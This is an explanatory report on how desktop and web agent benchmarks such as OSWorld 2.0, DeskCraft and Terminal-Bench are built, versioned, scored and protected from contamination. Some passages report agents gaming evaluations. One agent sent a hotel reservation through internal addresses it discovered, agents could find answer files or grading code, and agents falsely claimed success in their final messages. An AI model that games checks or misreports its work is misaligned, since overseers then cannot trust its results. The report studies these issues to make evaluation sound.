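A site stores its contents, such as emails, bank transactions and submitted forms, as structured text. The setup program loads the starting contents before a run, and the agent then uses the site through a browser. After the run, the checker reads the final contents and any files the agent uploaded. A reset restores the starting contents. Each run has its own identifier, stored in a browser cookie, so several agents can use the same site at once without affecting each other.

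### Live and self-hosted websites

Live websites are more realistic than copies, and agents will have to handle them in real use. But these sites change without notice and often block automated visitors. XLANG Lab lists several problems with the original OSWorld tasks that used live sites. Speedtest.net removed the option to export results as a file, which one task required. Budget.com, a car rental site, added a CAPTCHA. Other sites refused connections from certain networks, and booking tasks stopped working as their dates passed.

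Sites that block agents can make some of a benchmark's tasks unusable. *Back to Basics* (2026) tested agents on WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live sites, and kept only 536. Among those removed were 48 tasks judged impossible and 43 dropped because one site blocked the researchers' network. On that site, 93% of 86 attempts ended with the agent reporting a check for automated visitors. The paper also cut Online-Mind2Web from 300 tasks to 280 and warns that its scores are not comparable with scores on the full sets.

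*Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) points out that some evaluators count a CAPTCHA or a site outage as the agent's failure, while others do not report these events at all. Two agents of equal skill can therefore receive different scores on the same benchmark.

Tasks on live sites also go out of date. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of tasks from Mind2Web, an earlier web benchmark, expired within a year. Live sites are hard to use even for studying how agents cope with change. *TimeWarp* (2026) argues that meaningful changes to a website happen too slowly to test, and that the correct answer to a task may change along with the site. Other benchmarks use live sites anyway because they are more realistic. *CAP* (2026), which has 420 tasks on 108 live websites, warns that its scores will drift.

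A self-hosted site solves these problems but contains only what its builders put in, so an agent may look for a reasonable button or page that doesn't exist. For *WebHarbor* (2026), a set of copies of real websites, the developers instructed an AI system to carry out every task in a real browser and add any missing page, form or record. The system then repeats the whole task and looks for shortcuts. Each reset must restore the site byte for byte.

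Self-hosted sites can also contain traces of the test. In the hotel task where GPT-5.5 sent its reservation straight to the booking site, the internal addresses it found included the task number, which would not appear on a real booking site. XLANG Lab acknowledges that agents may learn to exploit such features over time. Agents in its environment can also still search the open web during a task.

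Self-hosted sites are better than live ones for comparing models, because a model tested in December gets the same pages as one tested in June. Results from them are weaker evidence of how an agent will perform on the live web, where it may encounter blocks, redesigns and outages.

### Simulated users

Agents in the original OSWorld could not ask questions, but in OSWorld 2.0 they can ask a simulated user, a language model given only a set of facts written for the task.

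In the visa task described earlier, Opus 4.7 asked this user for a new financial certificate. When the certificate arrived, the agent noticed that it was in a hidden folder under a random name. It also saw that the account number and deposit date hadn't changed, so it asked the user about that too. XLANG Lab treats this as good judgment. The hidden folder and random name probably came from the way the test delivers files, in which case the agent was reacting to the test setup.

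A simulated user can also give a wrong answer, and the agent then loses credit for a mistake it didn't make. To measure this, XLANG Lab took 20 points from the middle of each of 20 tasks and had people check the replies four models gave as the simulated user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of GPT-5.4 gave acceptable replies every time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did about 96% of the time. The lab chose Sonnet 4.6 as its simulated user.

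Two benchmarks in which agents mainly use software tools report similar reliability for their simulated users. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), reviewers found 4 wrong replies out of 312. In *MultiVerse* (2026), no reply broke the simulator's rules in 97 of 100 conversations. *MultiVerse* also cites older work on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, where the simulated user made errors in 40% to 47% of conversations. A later version of τ-bench reduced the error rate to 16% in a new set of tasks, which its developers attribute to tighter limits on what the user could do. Limiting what simulated users know and do seems to make them reliable.

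A simulated user can be reliable without being realistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 tasks. Many of the simulated users were so polite and forgiving that they created an "easy mode", according to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of the field. The simulated user in OSWorld 2.0 may have the same effect, because it answers clear questions immediately and correctly, while a busy colleague may answer late, vaguely or wrongly.

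Evaluators can also change the model that plays the user. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) ran OSWorld 2.0 with Qwen3.7-Plus as the agent, simulated user and judge, whereas XLANG Lab used Sonnet 4.6 as the simulated user and judge. The choice of user model may have little effect on scores. When *AppWorld-UL* changed it, the agent's scores had a standard deviation of only 1.4 to 2.2 points.

### Changes during a task

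In some OSWorld 2.0 tasks, new information arrives by email or team chat while the agent is working. In the purchasing task described earlier, the manager's messages appear as small notifications in the corner of the screen while the agent is reading something else, so it can easily miss them and keep following the old rules.

Such a failure is not always the agent's fault. The message may not have been sent, or the model may never have received the screenshot that showed it. The rule may also have changed before the agent had seen the old one, so it had nothing to revise.

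In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) built software to rule out these other causes. It waits until the application has displayed the old value, then changes it once, at the agent's next relevant request. It records which pages the application served and, separately, which screenshots reached the model. Before any agent runs, a scripted solution must complete the changed task, which shows that the task is still possible. A deliberately careless script must fail, which shows that the change matters.

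One set of tasks tested how agents handle an unannounced change by changing the location of a clinic session after the agent had seen it. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in 0 of 16 tasks when the confirmation page showed nothing extra, 2 of 16 when the page included a reminder and a link to the original record, and 15 of 16 when the page displayed the new location.

In a second set of tasks, an insurance limit changed before the agent approved a claim. Opus 5 rechecked the policy without help and succeeded in all 10 tasks. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 1 of 10, and in 9 of 10 when the approval page showed the current policy. The samples are small, and all the tasks take place in one invented workplace. Even so, the clinic results show that scores can depend heavily on where the designers put the new information, so two benchmarks described as testing changing environments could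 give the same model very different scores.

### The final state and quality control

For each task, the annotators also write a list of checkpoints describing what the computer should contain when the work is done. The checker tests these after the agent stops. For most checkpoints, it uses a program to test files or website contents. It uses a judge model for questions that a program cannot easily answer, such as whether an email suits its purpose.

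The finished task then goes through three rounds of checks:

1. A coding agent writes tests for the checker, small programs that apply the scoring rules to the expected solutions.
2. Two people independently complete the task from start to finish. They check that the instruction and environment contain everything an agent needs, and that the checkpoints cover the main work with sensible weights.
3. Several leading agents attempt the task. Annotators read the trajectories to find gaps in the scoring rules and solutions that nobody had expected.

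If any round turns up a disagreement, the annotators revise the task or its scoring. They remove tasks that remain impossible or ambiguous.

XLANG Lab checks the scoring for false positives, which give credit for work the agent did not do, and false negatives, which deny credit for work it did. A false positive could occur if a user asks for the shortest walking route but the checker looks only at the places along the way, because a driving route through the same places would also pass. To find such gaps, annotators inspect the tasks by hand, coding agents write tests designed to pass the checker without doing the task, and the trial runs show what real agents do. The lab pays particular attention to files, browser storage and the hidden interfaces of websites, where an agent might change the result without doing the task.

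A false negative denies credit for correct work, and a careless fix for a false positive can cause one. The checker for the walking route should also test the mode of travel, but if it required an exact match with one saved route, it could reject a correct answer with an address written differently. When the range of correct answers is limited, the lab uses checks that allow harmless differences or asks a judge model a narrow question. Otherwise, it makes the instruction more specific or drops the task.

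Some errors remained after this process. In the visa task, Opus 4.7 lost some credit because the checker did not treat two forms of the same answer as equal. Trial runs also reveal only the shortcuts that current models find, and a more capable model may find others after release.

### The expense claim from idea to test

The expense-claim task shows how these stages fit together. A researcher who attended the NeurIPS conference and gave a talk at Stanford wants to be reimbursed for the travel. The task meets the lab's conditions because no single document contains everything the claim needs.

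The instruction asks the agent to submit a claim for registration, flights and hotel. It says where to look for the receipts and tells the agent to follow a written guideline, but it gives no amounts or codes. The annotators spread those facts across the environment:

| What the agent needs | Where it is |
|---|---|
| Account codes, such as 10120 for conference airfare | The guideline, open in a word processor |
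| Receipts and flight tickets | Emails in MailHub |
| Proof of the charges | Transactions in VaultBank |
| Employee number and cost center | An earlier claim in ExpenseFlow, the expense site |
| A change to the claim | An email that arrives during the task |

Some of the documents are real, including an Airbnb receipt that lists four nights at $461.50 each, a service fee of $260.61, taxes of $247.38 and a total of $2,353.99. The agent has to pick out the total and match it with the bank record. XLANG Lab notes that synthetic receipts do not present this difficulty. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the simulated user before submitting the claim.

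The checker judges the final state by the submitted claim and its attachments, and it scores a nearly correct claim differently from a perfect one. The agent described earlier received partial credit after entering five expense lines and attaching three documents that it had assembled with a Python script. The task also went through the human check, and a contributor added a result for it to the lab's set of cross-checks, according to an activity log on Hugging Face.

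### DeskCraft's difficulty levels and scripted users

OSWorld 2.0 sorts tasks by how long a person would need. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *DeskCraft*, sorted theirs by what the agent has to do. DeskCraft has 538 tasks in 11 desktop programs, including tools for video, audio and 3D work. Of these, 386 are standard tasks with a fixed instruction, in three levels:

- **Level 1** asks for one clearly specified operation.
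- **Level 2** combines related operations, typically two to four that depend on each other.
- **Level 3** sets a larger goal with several connected parts, modeled on real professional work.

Kimi-K2.6 completed more than twice as many Level 3 tasks as GPT-5.4 (21.6% against 9.5%), although their overall scores on the standard tasks were close (33.8% and 31.6%). Their Level 2 scores were almost the same, at 41.0% and 40.7%.

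The level labels are imprecise. GPT-5.4 took an average of 25 steps on Level 1 tasks, which are supposed to involve a single operation. The mix of levels also varies by program, and some of the specialized programs have more Level 1 tasks, so a performance gap between levels can reflect the software as well as the length of the task.

The two benchmarks also divide the work of building checkers differently between people and models. In OSWorld 2.0, annotators write the checkers and a coding agent writes tests for those checkers. In DeskCraft, practitioners describe how to verify a task, a language model writes the checker, and a person and a model review it.

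The other 152 DeskCraft tasks include a simulated user who sends messages while the agent works. Wang and colleagues wrote the messages in advance, and a language model delivers each one after a set event, which may be a question from the agent, a certain number of steps or the agent's announcement that it has finished. This lets the user clarify a request, interrupt the work or ask for corrections. The user moves on to the next stage even if the agent has not finished the current one. The agent passes or fails based only on the final state of the computer.

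This script gives every agent nearly the same conversation, which makes their results easier to compare, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot reproduce the variety of real users. DeskCraft's updates are also easier to notice than those in OSWorld 2.0. In the setup for Kimi, DeskCraft's harness puts each new message directly into the model's input and marks it as highest priority, while an OSWorld 2.0 agent has to spot a notification or check its messages.

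GPT-5.4 completed 27.6% of the interactive tasks and Kimi-K2.6 completed 25.7%. Both scores are lower than on the standard tasks, but this does not prove that conversation makes tasks harder, because the interactive set contains no Level 1 tasks. Within the interactive set, both models did best when the user gave specific corrections and worst when they had to ask for missing information. Wang and colleagues found that the agents usually guessed and carried on, even though they had a way to ask.

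## How benchmarks change after release

A score applies only to the version of the benchmark it was measured on, and OSWorld has had several versions. Its maintainers have repaired faulty tasks, updated others as websites changed, and built a new set of tasks once agents could do most of the old ones. These changes improved the test but made scores from different dates harder to compare.

### The versions of OSWorld

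| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | April 2024 | First release, with 369 tasks |
| OSWorld-Verified | July 28, 2025 | Over 300 repairs to the same tasks, checkers and virtual machines |
| Later edits | Since July 2025 | New wording in more than 10% of the instructions |
| OSWorld 2.0 (v2026.06.24) | June 2026 | 108 new, longer tasks, with self-hosted websites and partial credit |
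| OSWorld 2.0 (v2026.08.08) | August 2026 | Changes to tasks and grading, and a subset that works offline |

About ten people worked for roughly two months on OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab collected problem reports from organizations that build or test agents, including Moonshot AI, OpenAI, ByteDance, Anthropic and Simular.

Many of the repairs dealt with live websites. The lab changed some checkers to check the web address instead of looking for a particular element in the page's code. It replaced SeatGeek, a ticket site that blocked automated visitors, with Ticketek. It also extended booking periods from four months to eight or more, so that agents would still find something to book.

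Other repairs let correct work pass. In one task, the agent has to join two CSV files (tables stored as plain text). The instruction doesn't cover the header rows, so the checker now accepts any valid way of handling them. The lab had also marked a task to customize the background of VS Code as impossible because the program's own options were not enough, but agents found that an extension could do it.

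The lab also changed the test computers. Scores had depended partly on the speed of the evaluator's machine, and LibreOffice could take a minute to open on a new cloud machine. The lab halved the size of the virtual machine image and made the setup program wait for each document to open. With up to 50 cloud machines running at once, a full test now takes less than an hour, down from more than ten.

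XLANG Lab wrote that it mainly changed the checkers and reworded instructions only when necessary, to keep scores as continuous as possible. Epoch AI describes a larger change, with updates to most of the instructions. New wording can change what an agent does, while a new checker changes only how the result is scored. Epoch AI notes that many people still call the repaired benchmark "OSWorld", so a score under that name may come from any version since 2024.

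OSWorld 2.0 is a separate benchmark, and its scores are not comparable with those from the original OSWorld. Its tasks are much longer and involve an average of 2.44 programs or services, up from 1.35, according to XLANG Lab. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified and later completed 20.6% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks.

The August version came out about six weeks after the first. Steel.dev warns that the two differ in tasks and grading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement defines the offline subset as the tasks that work without internet access.

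Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, gives results on the August tasks with the lab's later fixes. Anthropic also included fixes to the setup and grading scripts that it had reported to the lab.

### How repairs affect comparisons

By September, Claude Opus 5 had at least four published scores on OSWorld 2.0:

| Who ran it | Tasks | Partial score | Tasks completed |
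|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for the Opus 5 launch | Earlier task files | 70.6% | – |
| The benchmark's makers, as listed by OpenAI | August offline subset | 70.2% | – |
| Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark | Version not listed | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Anthropic, for the Fable 5.1 launch | August version with later fixes | 75.4% | 39.6% |

Anthropic's two runs used the same screen resolution, step budget and judge model, and both scores are averages of five attempts, so most of the 4.8-point rise probably comes from the changes to the tasks and grading.

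A rise of that size can distort a comparison between models. Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% on the repaired tasks, which is 7.3 points above the older Opus 5 score but only 2.5 points above the new one. Anthropic re-ran Opus 5 for this reason and warns that the new results are not directly comparable with those from earlier versions.

When a released benchmark has defects, its maintainers have to choose between making the test more accurate and keeping scores comparable over time. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on work done by typing commands. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order hardly changed. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 means the same order.

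This suggests that a faulty benchmark can still rank agents fairly well, even if it underestimates what they can do. The evidence is weaker for the top two or three agents, because a correlation across 19 agents can stay high when the leaders change places. The gains were also uneven. The largest gain that Terminal-Bench (2026) reported, 12.1%, was for Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's own coding harness.

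Repairs may also favor some agents because of who reports the problems. Developers are most likely to notice a faulty checker when it fails their own model, and several of the companies that reported problems in OSWorld also compete on it. Even when their reports are correct, faults that affect other models can remain.

An evaluator can also leave known defects in place. Anthropic did this with Toolathlon, a test of office and web work done through software tools. A few checkers had errors, such as an answer that used a code repository's old name, but Anthropic didn't fix them because they affect every model equally. A checker that rejects an unusual but valid method would affect models unequally, because only those that use the method would lose credit.

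### Versioning and re-running

The simplest remedy is to give each version of a benchmark a date or number and publish that label with every score. The version has to cover the tasks, the environment and the checkers together, because a change to any of them can change the result. In OSWorld 2.0, the label should also name the judge model and the simulated user. Anthropic used Opus 4.8 as the judge, while XLANG Lab had used Sonnet 4.6.

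A date does not tell evaluators how much has changed or which old results they can keep. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* describes a system with three kinds of update, borrowed from the way programmers number software:

- A **patch** has no meaningful effect on scores, so old results remain valid.
- A **minor** update changes only the checker. Evaluators keep the files from old attempts and grade them again, without running the agent.
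- A **major** update changes what the agent encounters, such as the instruction or the software. Evaluators must run the agent again on the tasks that changed.

For example, changing a checker to accept a second way of joining two CSV files would be a minor update, but changing even one word of an instruction would be a major one because the agent might act differently.

Terminal-Bench's developers numbered the August 2026 version 4.0, not 3.1, because they considered it a major update. They fixed 19 tasks, changed the computing resources available to agents and removed tasks that every current model solved in all five attempts. The set shrank from 74 tasks to 66. Removing easy tasks lowers scores even if the models stay the same. For example, the score of an agent that had solved 40 of the 74 tasks, including eight that were later removed, would fall from 54% to 48%.

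OSWorld 2.0 could use the same system only if evaluators kept the final files and website contents from every run. Its checkers read those, so saved screenshots and clicks would not be enough for most of the grading.

When old results can't be regraded, the models have to be re-run, which is expensive. Steel.dev lists one run of Claude Opus 4.7 on all 108 tasks at about $3,870, and one of GPT-5.5 at $2,750. Five runs of Opus 4.7, the number Anthropic used for its newer models, would cost over $19,000. Once a developer withdraws an old model, outsiders may be unable to re-run it.

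XLANG Lab also runs agents itself. To get on the verified OSWorld leaderboard, a developer gives the lab its agent's code or, if the lab trusts the developer, the agent's trajectories. The lab introduced this process because some evaluators had changed the environment or even the tasks to get higher scores, and few had any reason to report the errors they found.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when top scores are too close to the ceiling to separate models. Scores in the official record, copied in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), rose quickly:

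| By | Best single model | Best of any system |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | 43.9% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 60.8% (CoACT-1) |
| End of October 2025 | 62.9% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 69.9% (Agent S3) |
| End of January 2026 | 63.3% (Kimi K2.5) | 72.6% (Agent S3) |
| End of April 2026 | 80.4% (Holo3) | 80.4% (Holo3) |
| Early August 2026 | 86.0% (Claude Fable 5) | 90.2% (Intelligence-Indeed Agent) |

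The repairs account for little of this rise because all of these runs came after the July 2025 update, though the lab kept editing some instructions.

By June 2026, the leading models had similar scores. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4%, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 at 85.0%, and Opus 4.8 at 83.4%. The 2-point gap between the first and last is about seven tasks out of 361. Holo3's score, an average of two runs, had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so a gap this small could be due to chance.

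Mengqi Yuan, co-lead of OSWorld 2.0, called the first OSWorld "nearly saturated" in a talk that Snorkel AI published and gave this as the reason for building a successor. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both used OSWorld 2.0 to present their new models.

The new tasks revealed differences that the old ones had hidden. Four models had nearly the same score on OSWorld-Verified, but one did much better than the others when XLANG Lab ran them on OSWorld 2.0:

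| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, partial score | OSWorld 2.0, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 22.3% | 4.6% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 73.3% | 21.5% | 2.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 22.1% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 41.5% | 8.3% |

Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score of the four on the old tasks and nearly twice the partial credit of the others on the new ones. It may be better at long tasks, which OSWorld-Verified hardly tests. The other developers may also have trained their models more heavily on short tasks like those in OSWorld. These scores are consistent with either explanation.

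OSWorld 2.0 is still hard enough to distinguish between models. Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks in Anthropic's run, about twice the best result at the June launch. This is well above the 32.0% that Steel.dev gives as the best completion rate, but Anthropic's run included its own fixes.

### Contamination

Contamination means that a model has been exposed to a benchmark's tasks or answers. It can raise a score without making the model better at computer use.

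Training is one route by which benchmark material can reach a model. OSWorld's tasks, checkers and expected files have been public since 2024, and XLANG Lab has published trajectories from the verified runs. Developers collect training data from much of the public web, so they can include this material without intending to. Epoch AI rates this risk as medium for OSWorld.

The same could happen with OSWorld 2.0. Yuan said the team had released all the task code, the grading software, the code for the 31 websites and a set of trajectories. A model trained on a trajectory of the expense-claim task might have learned where to find the employee number, or even the number itself. Fable 5.1's training data extends to June 2026, the month the tasks came out, though this does not show that the data included them.

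XLANG Lab attributed the success of the leading agents in 2025 mainly to training on large collections of recordings of people using computers. A model that learns to use LibreOffice from such recordings has gained a real skill. But if the recordings closely follow the benchmark's tasks, the score will overstate how well the model handles other work.

An agent could also find the answers by searching the web during the test. OSWorld's virtual machines are connected to the internet, and Epoch AI notes that an agent could find the public dataset and download the finished file it was supposed to produce, though Epoch AI knew of no case where this had happened. In OSWorld 2.0, an agent that found the public grading code could read the conditions it had to meet.

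Evaluators can check for contamination by testing a model on newer material. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, a security benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark and 39.0% on a new version built from flaws found between June and August 2026. The older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Exposure to the older flaws may explain part of both drops, but the new flaws may also be harder to exploit.

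### Private, renewed and offline tasks

Benchmark makers can ask developers to keep tasks out of training. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* describes how Terminal-Bench data is marked with a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that developers can search for to find the data and filter it out. This works only if developers run the filter, and it can miss copies with the string removed.

Evaluators can restrict internet access to keep agents from finding benchmark answers through web search. Anthropic's system card includes a blocklist it used for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, but a blocklist can miss copies on unlisted sites. The offline subset of OSWorld 2.0 prevents such searches by letting evaluators disconnect the computer. However, the subset leaves out tasks that need the live web, and disconnecting the computer cannot undo exposure in training.

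Private tasks protect against both routes as long as they stay private. Harvey AI, which makes software for lawyers, keeps 120 problems in its Legal Agent Benchmark private, and Artificial Analysis runs models on them. Fable 5.1 met every condition in 19.1% of the public problems and 16.7% of the private ones, but it met a larger share of the individual conditions on the private set (93.3% against 90.8%). The two runs also used different harnesses and reasoning settings, so these results give no clear sign of contamination.

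The disadvantage of private tasks is that outsiders cannot inspect them. The 300 repairs to OSWorld began with reports from people who could examine its tasks and checkers, and many of those errors would probably have lasted longer in a private benchmark. Terminal-Bench argues for releasing tasks early because users find problems that the makers miss.

Writing new tasks is a compromise between private and public benchmarks, since the tasks can be used privately for a time and then published. The released code for the OSWorld 2.0 websites makes new tasks easier to produce, because other researchers can write them for the same sites. Each new set may be harder or easier than the last, so evaluators need to run older models on it too, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

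*Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark built from professionals' own work, combines public and private tasks by publishing only about 10% of them. Outsiders can study the public tasks, but memorizing them has a limited effect on a score that covers the whole set. If a model would otherwise complete 55% of the tasks, knowing every answer in the public tenth would add at most 4.5 points, compared with up to 45 if every task were public.

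Even 4.5 points can matter when scores are close. On Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 59.3%, Claude Opus 5 at 55.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 53.6% and Claude Fable 5 at 48.7%. OpenAI's table has only one figure per model, so readers can't compare the public and private parts from it to see whether a model did unusually well on the published tasks.

The table also does not give the version of Agents' Last Exam, although it gives the release date and subset for OSWorld 2.0. If the makers repair or replace private tasks, outsiders cannot compare the old and new files to judge the effect. A later score of 62% could then reflect a better model, easier tasks or more accurate checkers. To tell which, readers would need to know the benchmark version used for each score and see at least one older model re-run on the new version.

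## How a run is scored

A desktop benchmark usually scores a run by examining the computer after the agent stops. A program makes most of the checks, and a judge model, a language model used as a grader, may make those that a program cannot easily do. On live websites, evaluators cannot see the site's records, so a judge model or a person often has to score the whole run.

### What a final-state checker does

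Xie and colleagues give the example of deleting Amazon's cookies, the small records that a website keeps in the browser. The scoring begins when the agent stops or runs out of steps:

1. The harness prepares the computer, for example by saving an open file or reopening a program.
2. A function called a getter copies the evidence out of the virtual machine. In this task, the evidence is Chrome's stored cookies.
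3. An evaluator function compares the evidence with the required state. Here it looks for any cookie from Amazon.
4. The function returns 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds one.

Fetching the evidence can take more work than comparing it. Xie and colleagues had to open special connections into Chrome and the media player VLC, write extensions for VS Code, and decrypt account details in the mail program Thunderbird. Some correct answers also change over time, such as the number of citations a paper has. For these, the getter looks up the value at the moment of scoring. Writing and testing a checker took a graduate student about two hours per task.

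*Spider2-V* (2024), a benchmark of data science and engineering work, checks results in three ways. A checker may compare a file with a reference copy, extract one piece of information, such as the schedule of a data transfer, or run a script on the computer after the agent finishes to test whether what it built works.

A checker has to test the right property. One that tests only whether a report exists will pass a blank document. The instructions for reviewing checkers in *OS-Helix* (2026) require a checker to inspect the file's contents and to give little credit for a file that is empty, half finished, out of date or in the wrong folder. *Screen2Bench* (2026) found such gaps in a comparison set of 46 tasks, where the checks for 27 accepted an incomplete attempt.

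The checker can also break, for instance when it cannot open a file. If the only possible results are 1 and 0, a broken check may look like a failure by the agent. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers several operating systems, allows four results: PASS, FAIL, UNDETERMINED and ERROR. Evaluators can then look into the last two separately.

### Tasks that cannot be done

Each of the 30 impossible tasks in OSWorld is scored only on the agent's last action. According to *AnyAct* (2026), the score is 1 if that action is FAIL and 0 otherwise. An agent that gives up because it doesn't know how to proceed therefore scores 1, while one that correctly explains why the task is impossible but ends with DONE scores 0.

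Under this rule, an agent that answered FAIL to every task and did nothing else would pass the 30 impossible tasks out of 369, for a score of 8.1%. The best model that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024 with screenshots alone scored 5.8%. That baseline matters little for agents that now score above 80%, but a developer could still raise a score somewhat by making its agent quicker to give up, provided the agent did not also abandon tasks it could have completed.

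XLANG Lab removed impossible tasks from OSWorld 2.0. The nearest equivalents are tasks with missing or invalid information, which the agent can't finish without asking the simulated user. The score depends on the finished work, so the agent can't earn full credit just by noticing the problem.

### Binary completion and partial score

Most tasks in the original OSWorld are scored as pass or fail. XLANG Lab considered this too coarse for long tasks, because an agent that did almost nothing would get the same score as one that missed only a final check. OSWorld 2.0 tasks therefore have an average of about 27 checkpoints, and the agent gets weighted credit for each one it meets. The checker tests them all against the final state, so the agent can meet them in any order.

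Suppose a benchmark has N tasks. For checkpoint j of task i, let w_ij be the weight, and let c_ij be 1 if the agent met the checkpoint and 0 if it did not. The credit for the task is the weight earned divided by the weight available:

p_i = Σ_j (w_ij × c_ij) / Σ_j w_ij

The two headline scores both come from these credits:

- partial score = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N) / N
- binary completion = (number of tasks with p_i = 1) / N

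Epoch AI reports binary completion in its chart of OSWorld 2.0 results and keeps the partial score alongside it.

For example, an expense claim might have ten checkpoints worth 10% each: three amounts, three account codes, three attached receipts and the daily allowance. An agent that gets everything right except the allowance earns 90% credit, but the task counts as failed.

The weights affect only the partial score. If the allowance were worth 28% and the other nine checkpoints 8% each, the same mistake would leave a partial score of 72%, and the task would still count as failed. The people who built the task choose the weights, so a partial score depends on their judgment of what matters most.

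Partial scores and completion rates can rank agents in opposite orders. An agent that earned 90% of the credit on every task would have a partial score of 90% and a completion rate of 0%. Another that finished half the tasks and did nothing on the rest would score 50% on both. Someone who needs finished expense claims might prefer the second agent, because they would have to find and correct a mistake in every claim from the first.

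At the launch of OSWorld 2.0, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of the tasks. The completed tasks contributed 20.6 points to the partial score, so the other 34.2 points came from the 79.4% of tasks it did not finish. On average, it earned 34.2 / 79.4, or about 43%, on each unfinished task. The same calculation for other models gives:

| Model | Actions per turn | Tasks completed | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
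|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |

GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but completed five or six fewer tasks, a difference that could be chance. Readers need both scores because they can rank agents differently. XLANG Lab concludes that the strong agents make similar progress and differ more in how often they complete the task.

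An average score of about 40% can also combine very different runs. GPT-5.5 completed 14 tasks, earned partial credit on 74 and earned none on 20. It averaged about 53% on the partial-credit tasks, and many of those runs ended close to a usable result. Opus 4.7 also came close in the purchasing task, where it kept the workbook's structure intact but missed the approval for one purchase.

### Why checkpoints are not independent

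In a simplified model where a task has 27 independent checkpoints and an agent passes each with probability q, the agent would complete the task with probability q^27. To complete 20.6% of such tasks, it would need a q of about 0.94.

But an agent that passed 94% of its checkpoints would have a partial score of about 94%, and Opus 4.8's was 54.8%. If Opus 4.8 had instead passed each checkpoint with probability 0.548, it would have completed about one task in 11 million, but it completed about one in five.

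The successes therefore come in clusters, partly because some tasks suit an agent much better than others. An agent that met all 27 checkpoints in a fifth of its tasks and 12 of 27 in the rest would complete 20% of the tasks and have a partial score of about 56%, close to the real result.

Another reason is that one action can decide several checkpoints. In the purchasing task, an agent that misses one message from the manager is likely to get every condition on the budget and the vendor wrong. An agent that never submits an expense claim may also fail every check on the claim's contents.

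A task with 27 checkpoints gives less information than 27 separate tasks would. A small improvement in an agent, such as checking its messages before it finishes, could also raise the completion rate by more than you would expect from the number of mistakes corrected.

### Judge models and checklists

Some conditions have no exact test. One OSWorld 2.0 task asks the agent to find every spider in a video game clip and cover it with solid black, while keeping the clip's length and frame rate. A program can read the length and frame rate from the file, but it can't easily tell whether a dark shape is a spider. XLANG Lab uses a judge model for such conditions.

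The judge answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For the game clip, one question might be whether any part of a spider is still visible in a certain frame. Judges can answer such a narrow question more consistently than they can rate the edit out of ten, because two judges may have different ideas of what a 7 means.

Before using a checklist, XLANG Lab tests it on examples that people have labeled, including wrong results that resemble correct ones. It keeps the checklist only if the judge models are consistently accurate. In a separate trial on 20 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged the launch results, agreed with people on 98.5% of the checkpoints.

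In OSWorld 2.0, judge models determine 11.53% of the total score and no more than half of the score for any one task. Programs determine the rest. If the judge models wrongly rejected all the work they scored from a perfect agent, its partial score would fall by 11.53 points.

The judge's effect on the completion rate could be much larger. If an agent meets 26 checkpoints tested by a program and one tested by a judge, one wrong "no" from the judge fails the whole task. The effect therefore depends on how many tasks have at least one judged checkpoint, which the 11.53% figure does not measure.

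### Automatic judging on live websites

An evaluator who runs a copy of a shop's website can check its database to see what the agent ordered. On a real shop's website, the evaluator sees only what the agent saw. A fixed scoring rule, such as requiring the agent to reach a certain web address, can also stop working when the site changes its pages.

For Online-Mind2Web, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, introduced a judge called WebJudge. It reads the record of a run in three steps:

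1. A model lists the key points of the instruction. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. It keeps those at or above a set rating.
3. It reads the instruction, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, then answers "success" or "failure".

Selecting the screenshots solves problems with earlier judges. One received only the last screenshot, so it could miss a filter the agent had set several pages earlier. Another received every screenshot, which was too much material on long runs; OpenAI's Operator agent often produced more than 100 in a single task.

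WebJudge also ignores the agent's final message. Xue and colleagues found that agents sometimes made false claims in these messages, and that a judge that read them often marked failed runs as successful.

To test WebJudge, they had at least two people label every run by six agents, with a third person to settle disagreements. They then compared these labels with WebJudge's verdicts, using two different models as the judge:

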